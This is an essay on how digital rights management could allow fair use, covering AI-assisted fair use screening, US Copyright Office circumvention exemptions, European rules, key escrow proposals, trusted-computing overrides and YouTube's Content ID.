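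The limitations of AI are now much less of an obstacle to writing fair use into software. A current model can read a film review, examine the clip embedded in it, explain how one comments on the other and write a competent analysis of all four fair use factors. As recently as 2020, Yu reported the objection that nobody had shown that IBM's Watson, which had won a quiz show, or Google's AlphaGo, which had won at Go, could transfer its skill to copyright law. Today's language models are general enough that this objection no longer applies to them. Neither they nor judges can reliably predict how a use will affect a market.

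A model's accuracy at predicting fair use rulings is harder to measure. The model has probably read the well-known opinions in training, so it has to be tested on rulings issued afterwards, and there aren't many. If a model predicted 16 out of 20 new rulings correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. The test would also overstate how well the model would work in a DRM system if it used the facts as the judge stated them, because the judge has already heard the evidence and chosen which facts matter, while a DRM system would have to decide before anyone had gathered them.

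Even a perfect model of judicial reasoning couldn't match every ruling, because judges disagree with each other, as in *Sony*, and sometimes change their minds, as in the Ross case. A sensible test of the software is therefore whether it makes more mistakes than a competent copyright lawyer would with the same information.

A language model's better judgement partly answers the complaint about foresight. The model can compare an unfamiliar use with familiar ones, so the designers no longer have to list the permitted uses in advance. But it can't supply missing facts. If the lecturer types that the clip is for a class on editing, the model can judge whether such a class needs 40 seconds of film, but not whether the class exists. Other facts, such as the effect on sales, don't exist yet when the model has to decide.

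### Learning from past rulings

In *Fair Use by Design*, the legal scholar Elkin-Koren (2017) nevertheless argues that software should make a first judgement about fair use, because only an automated process can keep up with the automated removal of online material. The paper is mainly about websites rather than locked discs. Copyright owners use software to find copies of their works online and demand their removal. In 2015 Google received 558 million requests to remove addresses from its search results. A study that Elkin-Koren cites found that 7.3% of removal requests raised a possible fair use defence. At that rate, about 40 million of Google's requests would have raised one.

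Checking for fair use is easier for software that screens uploaded videos than for software in a DVD player. The uploader has already made the video, so the program can analyze the finished work instead of having to predict what someone will do with a clip.

The program would learn from past rulings. Legal scholars have already looked for patterns in them. Beebe, for example, studied more than 300 opinions and found that the result almost always matched the judge's finding on market effect. The program could learn such patterns with or without guidance and update itself as new rulings came out. It would then estimate the probability that each use was fair, and people would review the uncertain cases. Courts would check whether the program's error rate was acceptable instead of deciding each case themselves.

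In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a dispute over a 29-second home video of a child dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before demanding a removal. Its first opinion added that computer algorithms appeared to be a valid way to do so, but the court deleted that passage when it amended the opinion in 2016.

Elkin-Koren suggests proxies for facts outside the video. A web address ending in ".edu" could indicate an educational use, and advertisements could indicate a commercial one. The program could then treat commercial use as a sign of harm to the market. Yu adds that Amazon has data on which passages Kindle readers highlight, and Netflix has data on which scenes viewers replay, so software could estimate which part of a work is its "heart".

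Software using these proxies would have counted two facts against 2 Live Crew: the group sold its parody, and it took the most recognisable part of the original song. The appeals court did the same before the Supreme Court reversed its decision. A language model trained on *Campbell* would probably avoid this mistake, but it would still depend on proxies for facts it didn't have access to.

Software trained only to match the results of past rulings might also learn the wrong patterns. Sag studied more than 280 cases and found that defendants were more likely to win on fair use if the copyright owner was a person than if it was a company, although the owner's legal form isn't one of the four factors.

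Updating the software to reflect new court rulings also has a limit, because no court will rule on a new kind of use that the software blocks everywhere. Yu notes that a system trained on its own earlier decisions may also amplify their biases.

### Users who adopt the software's rules

In 2001 Burk was willing to include coded defaults in a larger scheme. By 2019 he was "increasingly chary" of them, however well-intentioned, and he also opposed screening by machine learning. His main reason was the history of the 1976 guidelines, whose voluntary word count teachers and judges had adopted because it was convenient. He reasoned that they would be even more likely to adopt the results of software that everybody already had to use, and that the designers' choices would gradually become what people meant by fair use.

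Burk's best evidence is the experience of one film-maker who published video essays about cinema on YouTube. He spent about a week privately uploading test clips to see which ones the site's filter would detect. He then chose the length of his clips, the order of the shots and even which studios' films to discuss so that the filter wouldn't flag his videos. None of these choices had much to do with the four fair use factors. A filter designed to recognise fair use might not have affected his work, but people would learn to edit for that filter too.

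Burk also asks who would pay for the software. Copyright owners and large platforms have the money and the motive, but the people who rely on fair use would probably not help design it. Owners would worry most about the software letting infringing copies through, while the public would lose most when it blocked fair uses. Human reviewers could catch both kinds of mistake only by checking every decision, which would remove the savings from automation. Outside auditors might not help much, since the code may be a trade secret and even experts can struggle to explain what a trained system has learned.

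Yu accepts that people would change their work to suit the software, but says they already do so to suit the law, as musicians did with samples after court rulings. He thinks it matters more whether software would make worse decisions than people do, or make bad ones more often. Most decisions about fair use never reach a court. Ordinary users make them by guessing what a judge would say, often without having read the latest cases, and many can't afford a lawyer. Cheap advice that was right most of the time could give cautious users more freedom.

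Much of this disagreement depends on what the software replaces. The lecturer's DVD player permits no copying, so even crude screening would be an improvement. A student who photocopies a chapter now decides alone whether the copying is fair, and would lose that freedom if the photocopier screened each copy. Elkin-Koren and Yu mostly have the first situation in mind, because software already removes a great deal of material without any check for fair use, and there they have the better case. Burk is right that screening would still change what people regard as fair. Newer technology does not prevent this and may strengthen the effect, because people may find a model's fluent reasons even more persuasive than a word count.

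### A score of 75%

Yu also suggests how a video platform could act on an uncertain score. It would publish a video if the probability of fair use was above 75% and block it if the probability was below 50%. Between those figures, it would publish the video but hold the revenue for perhaps six months or a year. A court could later reverse the decision and send the money to the other side. Yu treats the percentages as adjustable and the software's decisions as provisional until a court rules.

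A middle range is better than a plain yes or no because it lets people act first and argue later, much as they do under ordinary fair use. The lower threshold is harder to defend. If the scores are accurate, 45% of the videos that score 45% are fair, but the platform blocks them all. The makers of the fair ones would have to go to court to get them published, which few could afford. Lowering the threshold would let through more fair videos but also more infringing ones, and improving the software's legal reasoning can't settle how many of each to accept.

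Holding the revenue also works only when the use earns money that a court can later hand over, as a video with advertisements does. The lecturer's clip earns nothing, and for a use like that, the platform or the lock can only allow the copying or refuse it.

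## Exemptions granted in advance by officials

A second remedy keeps the lock but lets officials decide who may break it. Every three years, the US Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from the ban on breaking access locks. Officials weigh the fair use factors much as a judge would, but for a whole group of users at once and before most of them have copied anything. One current exemption lets college teachers, including the film lecturer, unlock a film to take a short excerpt for a class.

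### From petition to rule

The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, runs the procedure and recommends what the Librarian should do. The tenth round began in June 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) describes the stages:

1. *Petitions.* Anyone could ask for a new exemption, or for the renewal of an old one, until 24 August 2026.
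2. *Objections to renewals.* Opponents had until 28 September to argue that an existing exemption should not simply continue.
3. *Proposed classes.* On 28 October the Office announced which exemptions it intended to renew, and grouped the other requests into classes.
4. *Evidence.* Supporters must file their full case by 7 December. Opponents respond by 22 February 2027 and supporters reply by 22 March, without adding new evidence.
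5. *Hearings.* The Office holds these online and may send written questions afterwards.
6. *Recommendation.* The Register consults an agency of the Commerce Department, then recommends exemptions and drafts their wording.
7. *Rule.* The Librarian adopts the exemptions, which in this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

Supporters of a new exemption must prove that the use they want to make is lawful, which usually means persuading the Office that it is fair use. They must also show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder that use over the next three years. Officials then consider the effect on education, criticism and research, and on the market for the works.

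Congress required each exemption to cover "a particular class" of works. According to the Office's account of its latest rule in the Federal Register (2024), officials may narrow a class by who uses the works and for what purpose. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* has 27 entries, six of which concern film excerpts. These six separately cover documentaries and certain other films, noncommercial videos, nonfiction e-books, schools and colleges, open online courses, and teaching programmes at libraries and museums. A critic who earns advertising money from video reviews doesn't clearly fit any of them. In *Campbell*, the parody's commercial nature was one consideration among several, but under these exemptions, whether a use is commercial can decide whether it is permitted.

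Renewal used to require the same proof as a new request. Since the 2018 round, someone with personal knowledge of the use has only had to declare that people still need the exemption and that nothing important has changed. One or two paragraphs are normally enough. The Office refuses this quick renewal only if opponents produce evidence of a new development, such as a court ruling or a change in the market. It has occasionally asked supporters for more information too. After repeated petitions to renew the e-book exemption said that a Professor Buster was still working on a series of e-books about film-makers, the Office asked about the progress of the series.

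An exemption expires if nobody petitions to renew it. One exemption adopted in 2021 let people with physical disabilities bypass the locks on video games to use adapted controllers. Nobody petitioned to renew it in the 2024 round, so it was the only exemption the Register did not renew. Her decision was not based on whether disabled players still needed it.

The timetable is also slow for anyone who thinks of a new use. Someone who did so in September 2026 had just missed the deadline to petition. If the next round follows the same calendar, that person can petition in the summer of 2029 and, if successful, lawfully break the lock from October 2030.

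### Permission without a tool

The Librarian can't make exemptions from the bans on supplying tools, so people with permission to break a lock may have no lawful way to get the program they need. The bans also cover services, which creates doubt about exemptions for repair, because most owners of a broken machine want to hire someone to fix it. A repair company may be able to rely on the exemption when it unlocks a customer's machine, but it can't be certain that advertising the service is lawful.

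### The 2024 rule and research on AI

The ninth round ended in October 2024. The Office had received 38 petitions for renewal and 11 for new or broader exemptions, which it grouped into seven classes. About 50 written submissions followed, and 41 people from 19 groups spoke at three days of hearings.

The Librarian granted some of the new requests. Restaurants and shops gained the right to unlock food equipment, such as soft-serve ice cream machines, to repair it. The petitioners had asked for an exemption covering commercial and industrial equipment in general, but the Office thought they had proved their case only for food equipment.

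IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office refused to exempt "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. Researchers wanted to bypass the protections on generative AI models to look for bias, discrimination and other harmful output. An exemption for security research already existed, but supporters of the request pointed out that a biased answer isn't obviously a security flaw.

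The Register accepted that such research was important but concluded that the obstacles came from AI companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201. A company can suspend the account of a researcher who breaks its terms of service, and an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't restore the account. She thought Congress or other agencies were better placed to help.

Earlier that year, hundreds of researchers had signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. An exemption would have given researchers some of the legal protection they asked for, but it would not have stopped companies from suspending their accounts.

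The Register was right about the suspensions, and her view fits Park and Thomas's later finding that security researchers worried most about breach of contract. But an exemption might still have been useful, because courts don't have to share the Office's opinion of what counts as circumvention. In 2024 the Office doubted that switching internet addresses was circumvention, but in July 2026 the judge in Reddit's case thought it could be. A researcher who switches addresses to keep testing a model now has more reason to worry about section 1201 than when the Office turned the request down.

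AI developers have had more success with exemptions for text and data mining (using software to find patterns in large collections of works), but only if they work at a university. Two exemptions let researchers at nonprofit colleges and universities unlock films and e-books for this purpose. When publishers raised AI training during the current round, the Office replied that the exemption does allow researchers to break locks to compile training data, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter. A company that unlocked the same e-books to train the same model would have no exemption, even if a court would find its copying fair.

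### Repairing a hospital scanner

The software in a hospital scanner is often locked to everyone except the manufacturer's technicians. In the round that began in June 2020, independent repair companies asked for permission to bypass such locks to access the software that runs the machines and the manuals and service data stored on them.

The Register recommended the exemption in October 2021 after weighing the four fair use factors, and the Librarian agreed. The Register found that repair was probably transformative and that the software was functional rather than expressive. Repairers needed to use all of the software, so she gave little weight to the amount used. Manufacturers sold the software as part of the machine, and repair was unlikely to reduce those sales.

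Two trade associations for device manufacturers sued in February 2022. A trial judge dismissed the case, holding that the Library was immune from claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets courts overturn unreasonable decisions by federal agencies. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reversed, so courts can now review these exemptions as they review other copyright rules. By then another round was under way, in which the manufacturers opposed renewal and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, supported it, as Kerwin (2024) reports in *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption*. The Librarian renewed the exemption that October.

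The appeals court upheld the exemption on 1 September 2026, in an opinion by Judge Childs that appears in Law.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026). The court considered only whether the Librarian's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence officials had, and did not decide for itself whether repair is fair use.

The manufacturers mainly argued that repairers use repair software for the purpose its makers intended. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, the Supreme Court had held that a commercial use with the same purpose as the original usually counts against fair use. Childs replied that the manufacturers had never shown officials that separate repair software existed. One association had told the Office that the software's purpose was to operate the device, and one had denied that the software had any market apart from the devices.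 On that record, the Librarian could reasonably treat repair as a new use of operating software.

Childs also rejected the claim that independent repairers damage the market for the software. They take repair work from the manufacturers, but they don't sell copies of the software or keep copies for use on other machines. Childs compared the manufacturers' loss with the harm a scathing parody does to the original, which copyright law doesn't count either. This is the stronger half of the opinion. Calling a technician's use of a diagnostic program to find a fault a new use is a stretch, but the Librarian's view of the market didn't depend on that claim.

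The manufacturers then supplied the evidence that Childs had found missing. According to Gayed, AdvaMed, one of the associations that had sued, sent the Office sworn statements from device company executives. The executives said that servicing software and clinical software were different works behind different locks, and that manufacturers licensed the servicing software separately. The manufacturer Philips and trade groups for films, music and video games also objected to renewal.

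On 28 October, eight weeks after the ruling, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would renew every exemption that people had asked to keep except this one. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* confirms that the Office had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and set up ten classes for full consideration, one of which includes medical repair. Other classes concern captioning, playing discs, and removing viewer-tracking software from smart televisions. Gayed counts 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions, more than twice as many as in the previous round.

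The medical exemption stays in force until October 2027, and the Office has not rejected it. But the Office found that the new statements "may cast uncertainty" on the old evidence, so repairers have to make their case again from the beginning, in up to 25 pages plus supporting documents. One repairer, Trimedx, has described a repair for which it could not get the software keys, so the hospital could either pay the manufacturer's higher price or leave the machine broken.

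If manufacturers do sell servicing software separately, that matters for fair use, because a repairer who unlocks the software may be avoiding a purchase. But the argument is somewhat circular, since a manufacturer can create a market for access by locking the software and charging to unlock it, then cite that market as what an exemption would harm. The Office will have to decide whether the separate product has any value beyond getting past the lock.

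Officials did what no DRM system in use does when they heard from both sides, applied all four fair use factors and reached a decision that survived in court. The case also shows how little a favourable decision settles, because the lawsuit lasted four and a half years, longer than the exemption it first challenged, and the repairers who benefited from the result had to start defending the exemption again within weeks.

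### Who controls the officials

The President appoints the Librarian, and the Register has traditionally answered to the Librarian. The Trump administration has tried to dismiss the current Register, Shira Perlmutter, who sued to keep her job. The Supreme Court refused to let the administration remove her while the case continues, according to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*. The administration has since asked the appeals court again to allow her removal during the case, Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports.

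In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, a bill that would have the president appoint the Register with the Senate's approval. It would also end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office and give several of the Library's powers to the Register. The bill then went to the Senate. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) objects in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that the bill would make an influential office more political and remove some of the few checks on it.

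Letting the president dismiss the Register of Copyrights would be a limited change, since the Librarian of Congress, a presidential appointee, already signs the exemptions. But the Register does the detailed work, and Librarians normally follow her advice. She would have less protection than a federal judge, who keeps the job after an unpopular fair use ruling. Her mistakes also apply to the whole country for three years, while another judge may soon rule differently on fair use.

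### Europe asks the owner to help

Under Article 6(4) of the European Union's 2001 copyright directive, copyright owners are supposed to give people who are entitled to certain exceptions a way to use them, for example by sending a library an unlocked copy. If owners don't do this voluntarily, national governments must take "appropriate measures" to make them, but users still may not break the lock themselves.

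This avoids the American problem with tools, because a lecturer who receives an unlocked clip doesn't need an unlocking program. But the lecturer then depends on the studio, which may be slow or supply a worse copy.

Article 6(4) covers teaching, disability and some copying by libraries, but it doesn't require governments to help people who want to quote, review or parody a work. Owners have the most reason to obstruct those uses. The original text also didn't apply to works that people obtain on demand under a contract, such as films from a streaming service. A 2019 directive removed that limit for certain kinds of teaching, preservation, and text and data mining, but not for the other exceptions.

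Britain implemented Article 6(4) by letting users send a notice of complaint to a government minister, the Secretary of State, when a lock stops them from doing something on a statutory list. The minister can order the owner to provide a way to do it, and the user can sue an owner who disobeys. The procedure, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, doesn't cover on-demand works supplied under a contract.

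None of the users in Akester's study had tried this procedure, but her evidence is old and comes from selected groups rather than government records. EU countries chose their own procedures, and there appears to be no combined count of how many people have used them. The American procedure is clearly busier, with 68 petitions in the current round if Gayed's count is right. Its petitioners are mostly organisations, though, and each successful petition helps everyone the exemption covers, whereas a British complainant does all the work to solve what may be one person's problem.

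| | US rulemaking | EU Article 6(4) | UK complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About 14 months from petition to rule, once every three years | Varies by country, and owners may act voluntarily first | No deadline for the minister |
| Cost to the user | A short form to renew, or a full legal and factual case for something new | Varies by country | A written complaint, then a lawsuit if the owner disobeys |
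| Coverage | Any lawful use that supporters can prove the ban hinders | Listed exceptions, without quotation, criticism or parody | Listed acts, excluding on-demand works under contract |
| Who decides | The Librarian, on the Register's advice, subject to review by courts | Whichever body each country chooses | A government minister |

The American system has the best record of the three. It has no fixed list of eligible uses, and its officials give reasons for their decisions and have repeatedly granted exemptions that large companies opposed. Europe's idea of making the owner supply a usable copy is better for people who can't break a lock themselves. The American system would help more of these people if Congress let the Librarian exempt tools for breaking locks as well as uses.

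None of these procedures suits a use that is both new and urgent. A group like 2 Live Crew, with a parody to release this summer, would have had to petition before writing it. Organisations with lawyers and a recurring need, such as universities and repair companies, can plan around a three-year cycle. A critic who wants a clip from a film that came out on Friday has to break the lock without permission or go without.

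## Keys released on request by a third party

A third remedy, known as key escrow, would have a trusted body hold the keys to locked works and release them to people who wanted to make fair use of them. The critic who wants a clip from Friday's film would fill in an online form and receive a key. Burk and Cohen set out a detailed version in 2001. They combined it with coded defaults, so that people would need to apply only for uses the software didn't already allow.

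### The price of legal protection

Copyright owners had little commercial reason to offer either coded defaults or keys, so Burk and Cohen proposed making each a condition of a legal benefit that owners wanted.

| | Coded defaults | Key escrow |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner must do | Build in an allowance based on people's ordinary private copying | Deposit the keys with the escrow agent |
| What the owner loses by refusing | The ability to enforce the copyright in American courts | The protection of the ban on breaking locks |
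| Works covered | American works only | American and foreign works |
| Existing rule that it resembles | Owners must register an American work before suing over it | Owners who register late lose some of the money they could otherwise claim |

An owner who deposited no keys could still lock a film and sue anyone who infringed its copyright. But section 1201 would no longer protect the lock, so users would have what Burk and Cohen call a "right to hack". Congress would have to loosen the bans on supplying tools for breaking locks. If the keys were in escrow, the owner could still sue people who broke the lock without getting a key from the escrow agent, although those people might have a constitutional defence.

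The agent would be a public institution, preferably the Library of Congress, which already receives copies of published works and has a tradition of protecting readers' privacy. Taxes, a small fee on copyright owners, or both would pay for it. Burk and Cohen thought a private agent was unlikely because owners wouldn't willingly fund free access to their own works, and charging fair users would defeat the purpose.

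The idea of a trusted third party came from online commerce, where companies had offered to vouch that an encryption key belonged to a particular person. Uncertainty about who would be liable for mistakes had helped to hold that business back, so under the proposal Congress would give the escrow agent immunity from copyright claims. Works containing trade secrets would be exempt from escrow unless they were on sale to the public. The key to a program would also have to let programmers decompile it.

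Mark Stefik and Alex Silverman had proposed a Digital Property Trust in 1997. Representatives of the copyright industries and consumer groups would have run it together and administered fair use access. Burk and Cohen preferred a public body because it would be accountable and likely to last. A public body would also have avoided the kind of deadlock that ended the Conference on Fair Use.

### Why the agent does not judge

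In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules from liability rules. Under a property rule, people need the owner's consent before they take or use something, as when they buy a house. Under a liability rule, they can act first and pay compensation afterwards. For example, a driver who dents a parked car owes its owner for the repair, even though they didn't agree on a price before the accident.

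Fair use works like a liability rule, because the user copies first and pays only if a court finds the copying unfair. A lock replaces this with a property rule by requiring permission before any copying.

Burk and Cohen wanted to keep the liability rule, so they looked for someone who could unlock a work without deciding whether the use was fair. They ruled out the owner, who has the strongest reason to refuse the uses that most benefit the public, such as hostile reviews. In *Campbell*, for example, the publisher refused permission for a parody.

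Burk and Cohen also considered letting users go to court for permission. Patent law has a similar procedure. Before selling a product, a company can ask a judge to declare that the product doesn't infringe a patent. For fair use, Burk and Cohen thought that only well-funded firms would bother, and only when they expected to gain more than the case cost. Nobody would sue for permission to make a spur-of-the-moment copy. Even if judges decided every request correctly, requiring users to ask first would turn fair use into a property rule.

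The escrow agent would issue keys without examining the applicant's purpose or requiring proof. Some hospital record systems have a similar emergency override, which lets a doctor open a file first and justify it later. Receiving a key wouldn't make the copying lawful. The copyright owner could still sue for infringement, and a judge would weigh the four fair use factors using evidence of what the user had done.

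Releasing keys on request handles unforeseen uses better than coded defaults or official exemptions do, because nobody has to predict the use. But the agent would give a key to a pirate as readily as to a critic. Burk and Cohen relied on records to discourage piracy, and those records threaten anonymity.

### An anonymous parody

Suppose someone who works in the film industry wants to post an anonymous parody of a studio's new film. The parody needs four minutes of clips, but the coded default allows only one minute. The parodist could have copied the scenes from a television broadcast with a video recorder without anyone knowing, but under the escrow plan has to apply for a key.

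In Burk and Cohen's preferred version, the agent keeps no record of applicants. The parodist would be as anonymous as someone using a video recorder, and perhaps more anonymous than someone who borrows a film from a library. Burk and Cohen expected this version to be politically unacceptable because copyright owners would want to trace pirated copies.

Their second-best version works like this:

1. The agent records the parodist's name and issues a key that is unique to this applicant, or the unlocked film carries a *watermark*, a hidden mark that identifies the copy.
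2. The parody appears, and the studio asks the agent who obtained keys to the film. The agent refuses.
3. The studio asks a court to order the agent to reveal the name. It has to show actual piracy, for example that complete copies of the film with the parodist's watermark are circulating.
4. Evidence that the parody itself goes too far is not enough, because Burk and Cohen exclude both arguable fair use and "garden-variety infringement".
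5. If no court orders disclosure, the agent destroys the record after a set period. It may not sell the record in the meantime.

The studio might still find the parodist another way. Armstrong (2006), in *Digital Rights Management and the Process of Fair Use*, notes that copyright owners can already compel internet providers to identify suspected infringers, so anyone who posts an anonymous parody runs that risk. Key escrow also puts the parodist's name on a list before the parody exists. Someone could leak the list, or a later Congress could open it to more people. Armstrong points out that the USA PATRIOT Act had already weakened the privacy of library records, which Burk and Cohen had taken as their model.

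Burk and Cohen conceded that having to apply for a key would deter some lawful uses even under the strictest privacy rules, and they refused to support any version of the system with weaker ones. A parodist who feared losing their job, for example, might still reasonably decide not to apply. Burk and Cohen also opposed an Australian law that let people obtain an unlocking tool only if they signed a declaration that they would use it for permitted purposes.

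### Leaked keys and free films

Copyright owners would worry about applicants who passed on their keys or the unlocked works. Burk and Cohen would accept copy protection on the keys and penalties for duplicating them, but not a ban on tools that could duplicate them. They point out that owners could trace a pirated copy to an applicant, which isn't possible with a home-made videotape.

Tracing helps only after a copy has leaked. One dishonest applicant using a false name would be enough to cause what Felten called "break once, infringe anywhere". If pirated copies of the film are already easy to find, one more does little harm. The risk is much greater for a new release or a work whose protection has not been broken. A central store of keys would also attract thieves, since a single theft could unlock many works.

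Another weakness of the plan is that nobody checks whether applicants have paid for the work. Burk and Cohen even suggest that people might gain a right to return to a work for certain purposes after their subscription ends. But an agent that asks no questions can't tell a scholar with a lapsed subscription from someone who wants to watch a rental film for free. Home viewing isn't one of the owner's exclusive rights, so the owner might struggle to sue for infringement. Requiring proof of purchase would help, but it would also identify most of the applicants.

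Running the system would take more than a simple online form. The agent might need several keys for one streamed film, one for each picture resolution. A key alone wouldn't let the film lecturer's DVD player copy anything, so users would also need suitable software.

### Treaty limits

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from making the enjoyment or exercise of copyright depend on a formality. A requirement to build in coded defaults could count as a formality, so Burk and Cohen would impose it only on American works, which the United States may treat more strictly than foreign ones. They expected some foreign publishers to include the defaults anyway to reduce applications for keys.

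Key escrow would cover foreign works too. Burk and Cohen argue that this is allowed because an owner who deposits no keys keeps the whole copyright and loses only the special protection for the lock. However, the 1996 WIPO treaty requires countries to protect locks and incorporates Berne's rule against formalities. Burk and Cohen answer that American law already protected locks adequately before 1998, partly by making people liable for helping others to infringe, and that this older protection would continue without any deposit. Supporters of the 1998 Act had said the United States needed it to comply with the treaty, so another government could have disputed this answer.

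Berne and TRIPS, a trade agreement, also restrict exceptions to copyright to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In June 2000 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that an American exception for small businesses that play radio and television broadcasts failed this test. Some scholars thought fair use might fail it too. Burk and Cohen reply that courts already consider market harm when they apply fair use, and that the treaties expressly permit many fair uses, such as news reporting. This objection applies more to fair use itself than to key escrow, because releasing a key does not make any unlawful copying lawful.

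### A second-best solution

Burk and Cohen admitted that their plan was worse than ordinary fair use of a printed book. Applying for a key takes time, and servers sometimes fail. Even a quick form would discourage some uses, especially in teaching and research, where plans often change along the way. They defended the plan as "the best of a bad situation", since they expected owners to lock their works anyway.

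Burk and Cohen thought the alternatives were less promising. The Copyright Office could exempt more uses, but its first round, in 2000, had produced only two narrow exemptions, one for lists of websites that filtering software blocked and one for works whose locks had failed or become obsolete. Courts could strike down the bans, but Burk and Cohen expected judges to consider challenges one at a time. Even if a challenge succeeded, publishers could still use locks, and many people would lack the skill to break them.

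Copyright owners could also give up locks and use watermarks to trace pirated copies, which would let people copy without requesting a key first. But if sellers linked every copy to a named buyer, all readers would lose their anonymity, not just those who needed keys.

Burk and Cohen were right in their prediction about the courts, as *Green* later showed, but too pessimistic about the Copyright Office, which has since supported many more exemptions.

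They were also uneasy about relying on Congress. Special interests had often captured copyright legislation, and laws that steer technology can do harm. Rules requiring seat belts and airbags made cars safer, but a law requiring telephone equipment to support wiretaps weakened the privacy of calls. Burk and Cohen replied that the market was pushing owners towards less flexible locks, so something else had to push the other way. That is a good argument that legislation was necessary, but it doesn't explain why a Congress that had recently passed section 1201 would agree to it.

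### Claiming a right instead of asking for a key

Armstrong objects that people who need a key still need permission, whereas readers can quote a printed book without notifying anyone. He overstates the difference a little when he writes that users would get keys "upon a proper showing", since Burk and Cohen would require no showing. But he is right that users must wait for a third party to release the key. He also points out that the uses beyond the coded defaults, such as quoting the core of a controversial book, are often the ones for which people most want privacy.

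His own plan would let users overrule the lock themselves. It builds on LicenseScript, a rights expression language from a group of Dutch researchers. LicenseScript lets users claim rights the publisher hasn't granted, but only for acts the publisher has programmed the software to recognise. Their example accepted six purposes, including criticism and education but not parody. The example also wrote the user's name into a record that travelled with the file, where later users could read it.

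In Armstrong's version, the user tells the player that a use is fair and gives a reason. The player has to allow it, even if that means copying the whole work. It logs the use and the reason, but identifies the user only by a code number. A separate body holds the matching name and reveals it if the copyright owner can show signs of substantial infringement. People who want more certainty can still ask for approval beforehand. A textbook author might do so, while a reviewer with a leaked copy of an album would probably rather copy the extracts without asking first.

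The escrow agent in Burk and Cohen's plan would know who had obtained a key, but wouldn't need to know what that person did with it. Under Armstrong's plan, the copyright owner could learn what someone had done but not who it was. Armstrong's plan could be worse for the parodist, because the studio might see that someone had copied four minutes for a parody and guess who it was from a small group of suspects. Armstrong concedes that an unusual request can reveal who the user is, and that the log could deter the people his system is supposed to help.

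### Sun's Project DReaM

In *Enshrining Fair Use in DRM*, Doctorow (2002) asked OASIS on EFF's behalf to support key escrow in the standard rights language it was developing. Each file would identify its escrow agent or show that it had none, in which case users could break the lock. Applicants would communicate with the agent under temporary numbers. Doctorow called escrow "problematic" and did not commit EFF to it, but knew of no other technical proposal that left room for unauthorised uses. In 2006, Armstrong still found no existing system that clearly combined built-in allowances with permission on request.

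The computer company Sun Microsystems came closer to a working product with Project DReaM, which it announced in 2005. Its design would work with any hardware and tie licences to people instead of devices, according to Converge Digest's *Sun unveils Open Media Commons*. Computerworld's *Sun releases DRM project as open source* reports that Sun planned to publish the code, hoping to create a single standard.

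EFF objected that open DRM would still block lawful uses. Publishers could also decide whether to include the protection for fair use, according to the Institute for the Future of the Book. Burk and Cohen wanted to take that decision away from owners. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, an EFF board member, supported the project, but *Lessig, Stallman on 'Open Source' DRM* (Webster, 2006) relays a programmer's complaint that open code was no excuse for software that restricted its users.

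By early 2008 the project had produced papers on how DReaM might support fair use and Creative Commons licences, which let people reuse works on stated terms. Susan Landau, who introduced the papers, acknowledged an "inherent contradiction" in DRM that supports either one. In *Is it possible to design non-defective DRM?* (2008), Creative Commons called the project perhaps the first honest attempt at such a system outside universities, but suspected it would fail. Any such system would have to determine which uses were fair or trust its users, and also protect their privacy.

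### Owner override

Schoen's owner override for trusted computing needs no third party. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) explains that he began sketching it after developers asked how they could redesign the technology mainly to help users. The owner would have to be physically present to make the security chip misreport what software the computer was running, and could then obtain a film's key for a player the studio hadn't approved.

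Of these designs, the override comes closest to the freedom of someone copying from a printed book. The user doesn't have to apply for permission and leaves no record, and the studio can sue later. But Armstrong considers the override too blunt to replace DRM designed around fair use. Schoen accepted other drawbacks. Online games couldn't use the chip to detect cheats, and research projects that run on volunteers' computers couldn't be sure the results were genuine. Employers, as the owners, could still control their staff's computers.

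The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold, writing for Stanford CIS (2003), compared the override with a law against misusing reports about a computer's software. He wasn't sure which was better, partly because companies could disguise an attempt to shut out competitors as a security measure. EFF (2004) was still warning the companies behind trusted computing that their chips were easy to abuse.

### Why none became standard

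Film studios and record companies could choose which DRM systems to use, and these designs gave them little reason to switch. TV Technology's *Sun promotes open-source DRM* reports that analysts thought Sun would need content owners' support. Armstrong thought a shop with DRM designed for fair use might attract customers but would have little to sell them. After record companies dropped DRM from downloads, people who bought music no longer needed keys, but streaming services still released keys on the content owners' terms.

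Burk and Cohen expected copyright owners to resist putting keys in escrow, so they wanted Congress to withhold legal protection from locks whose keys weren't deposited. Congress never did, so owners kept the protection of section 1201 without having to deposit any keys.

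## Upload filters with exceptions and disputes

A fourth remedy lets the machine act first and gives people a way to dispute the result. Video platforms such as YouTube use upload filters, which compare uploads with a database of protected works. The copyright owner chooses whether the platform blocks a matching video, runs advertisements on it that earn the owner money or leaves it alone. An uploader who thinks the use was fair can object. Unlike key escrow, this design is used on a huge scale, partly because copyright owners make money from it.

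### How Content ID finds a match

YouTube launched its filter, Content ID, in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over its users' uploads. Copyright owners supply reference files, and the software calculates a *fingerprint* of each one, a compact description of its sound or picture. It then calculates a fingerprint of every upload and checks it against the reference fingerprints. It can recognise a melody as well as a particular recording, so someone who plays a protected song on the piano at home may get a claim from the song's publisher. One video can attract several claims.

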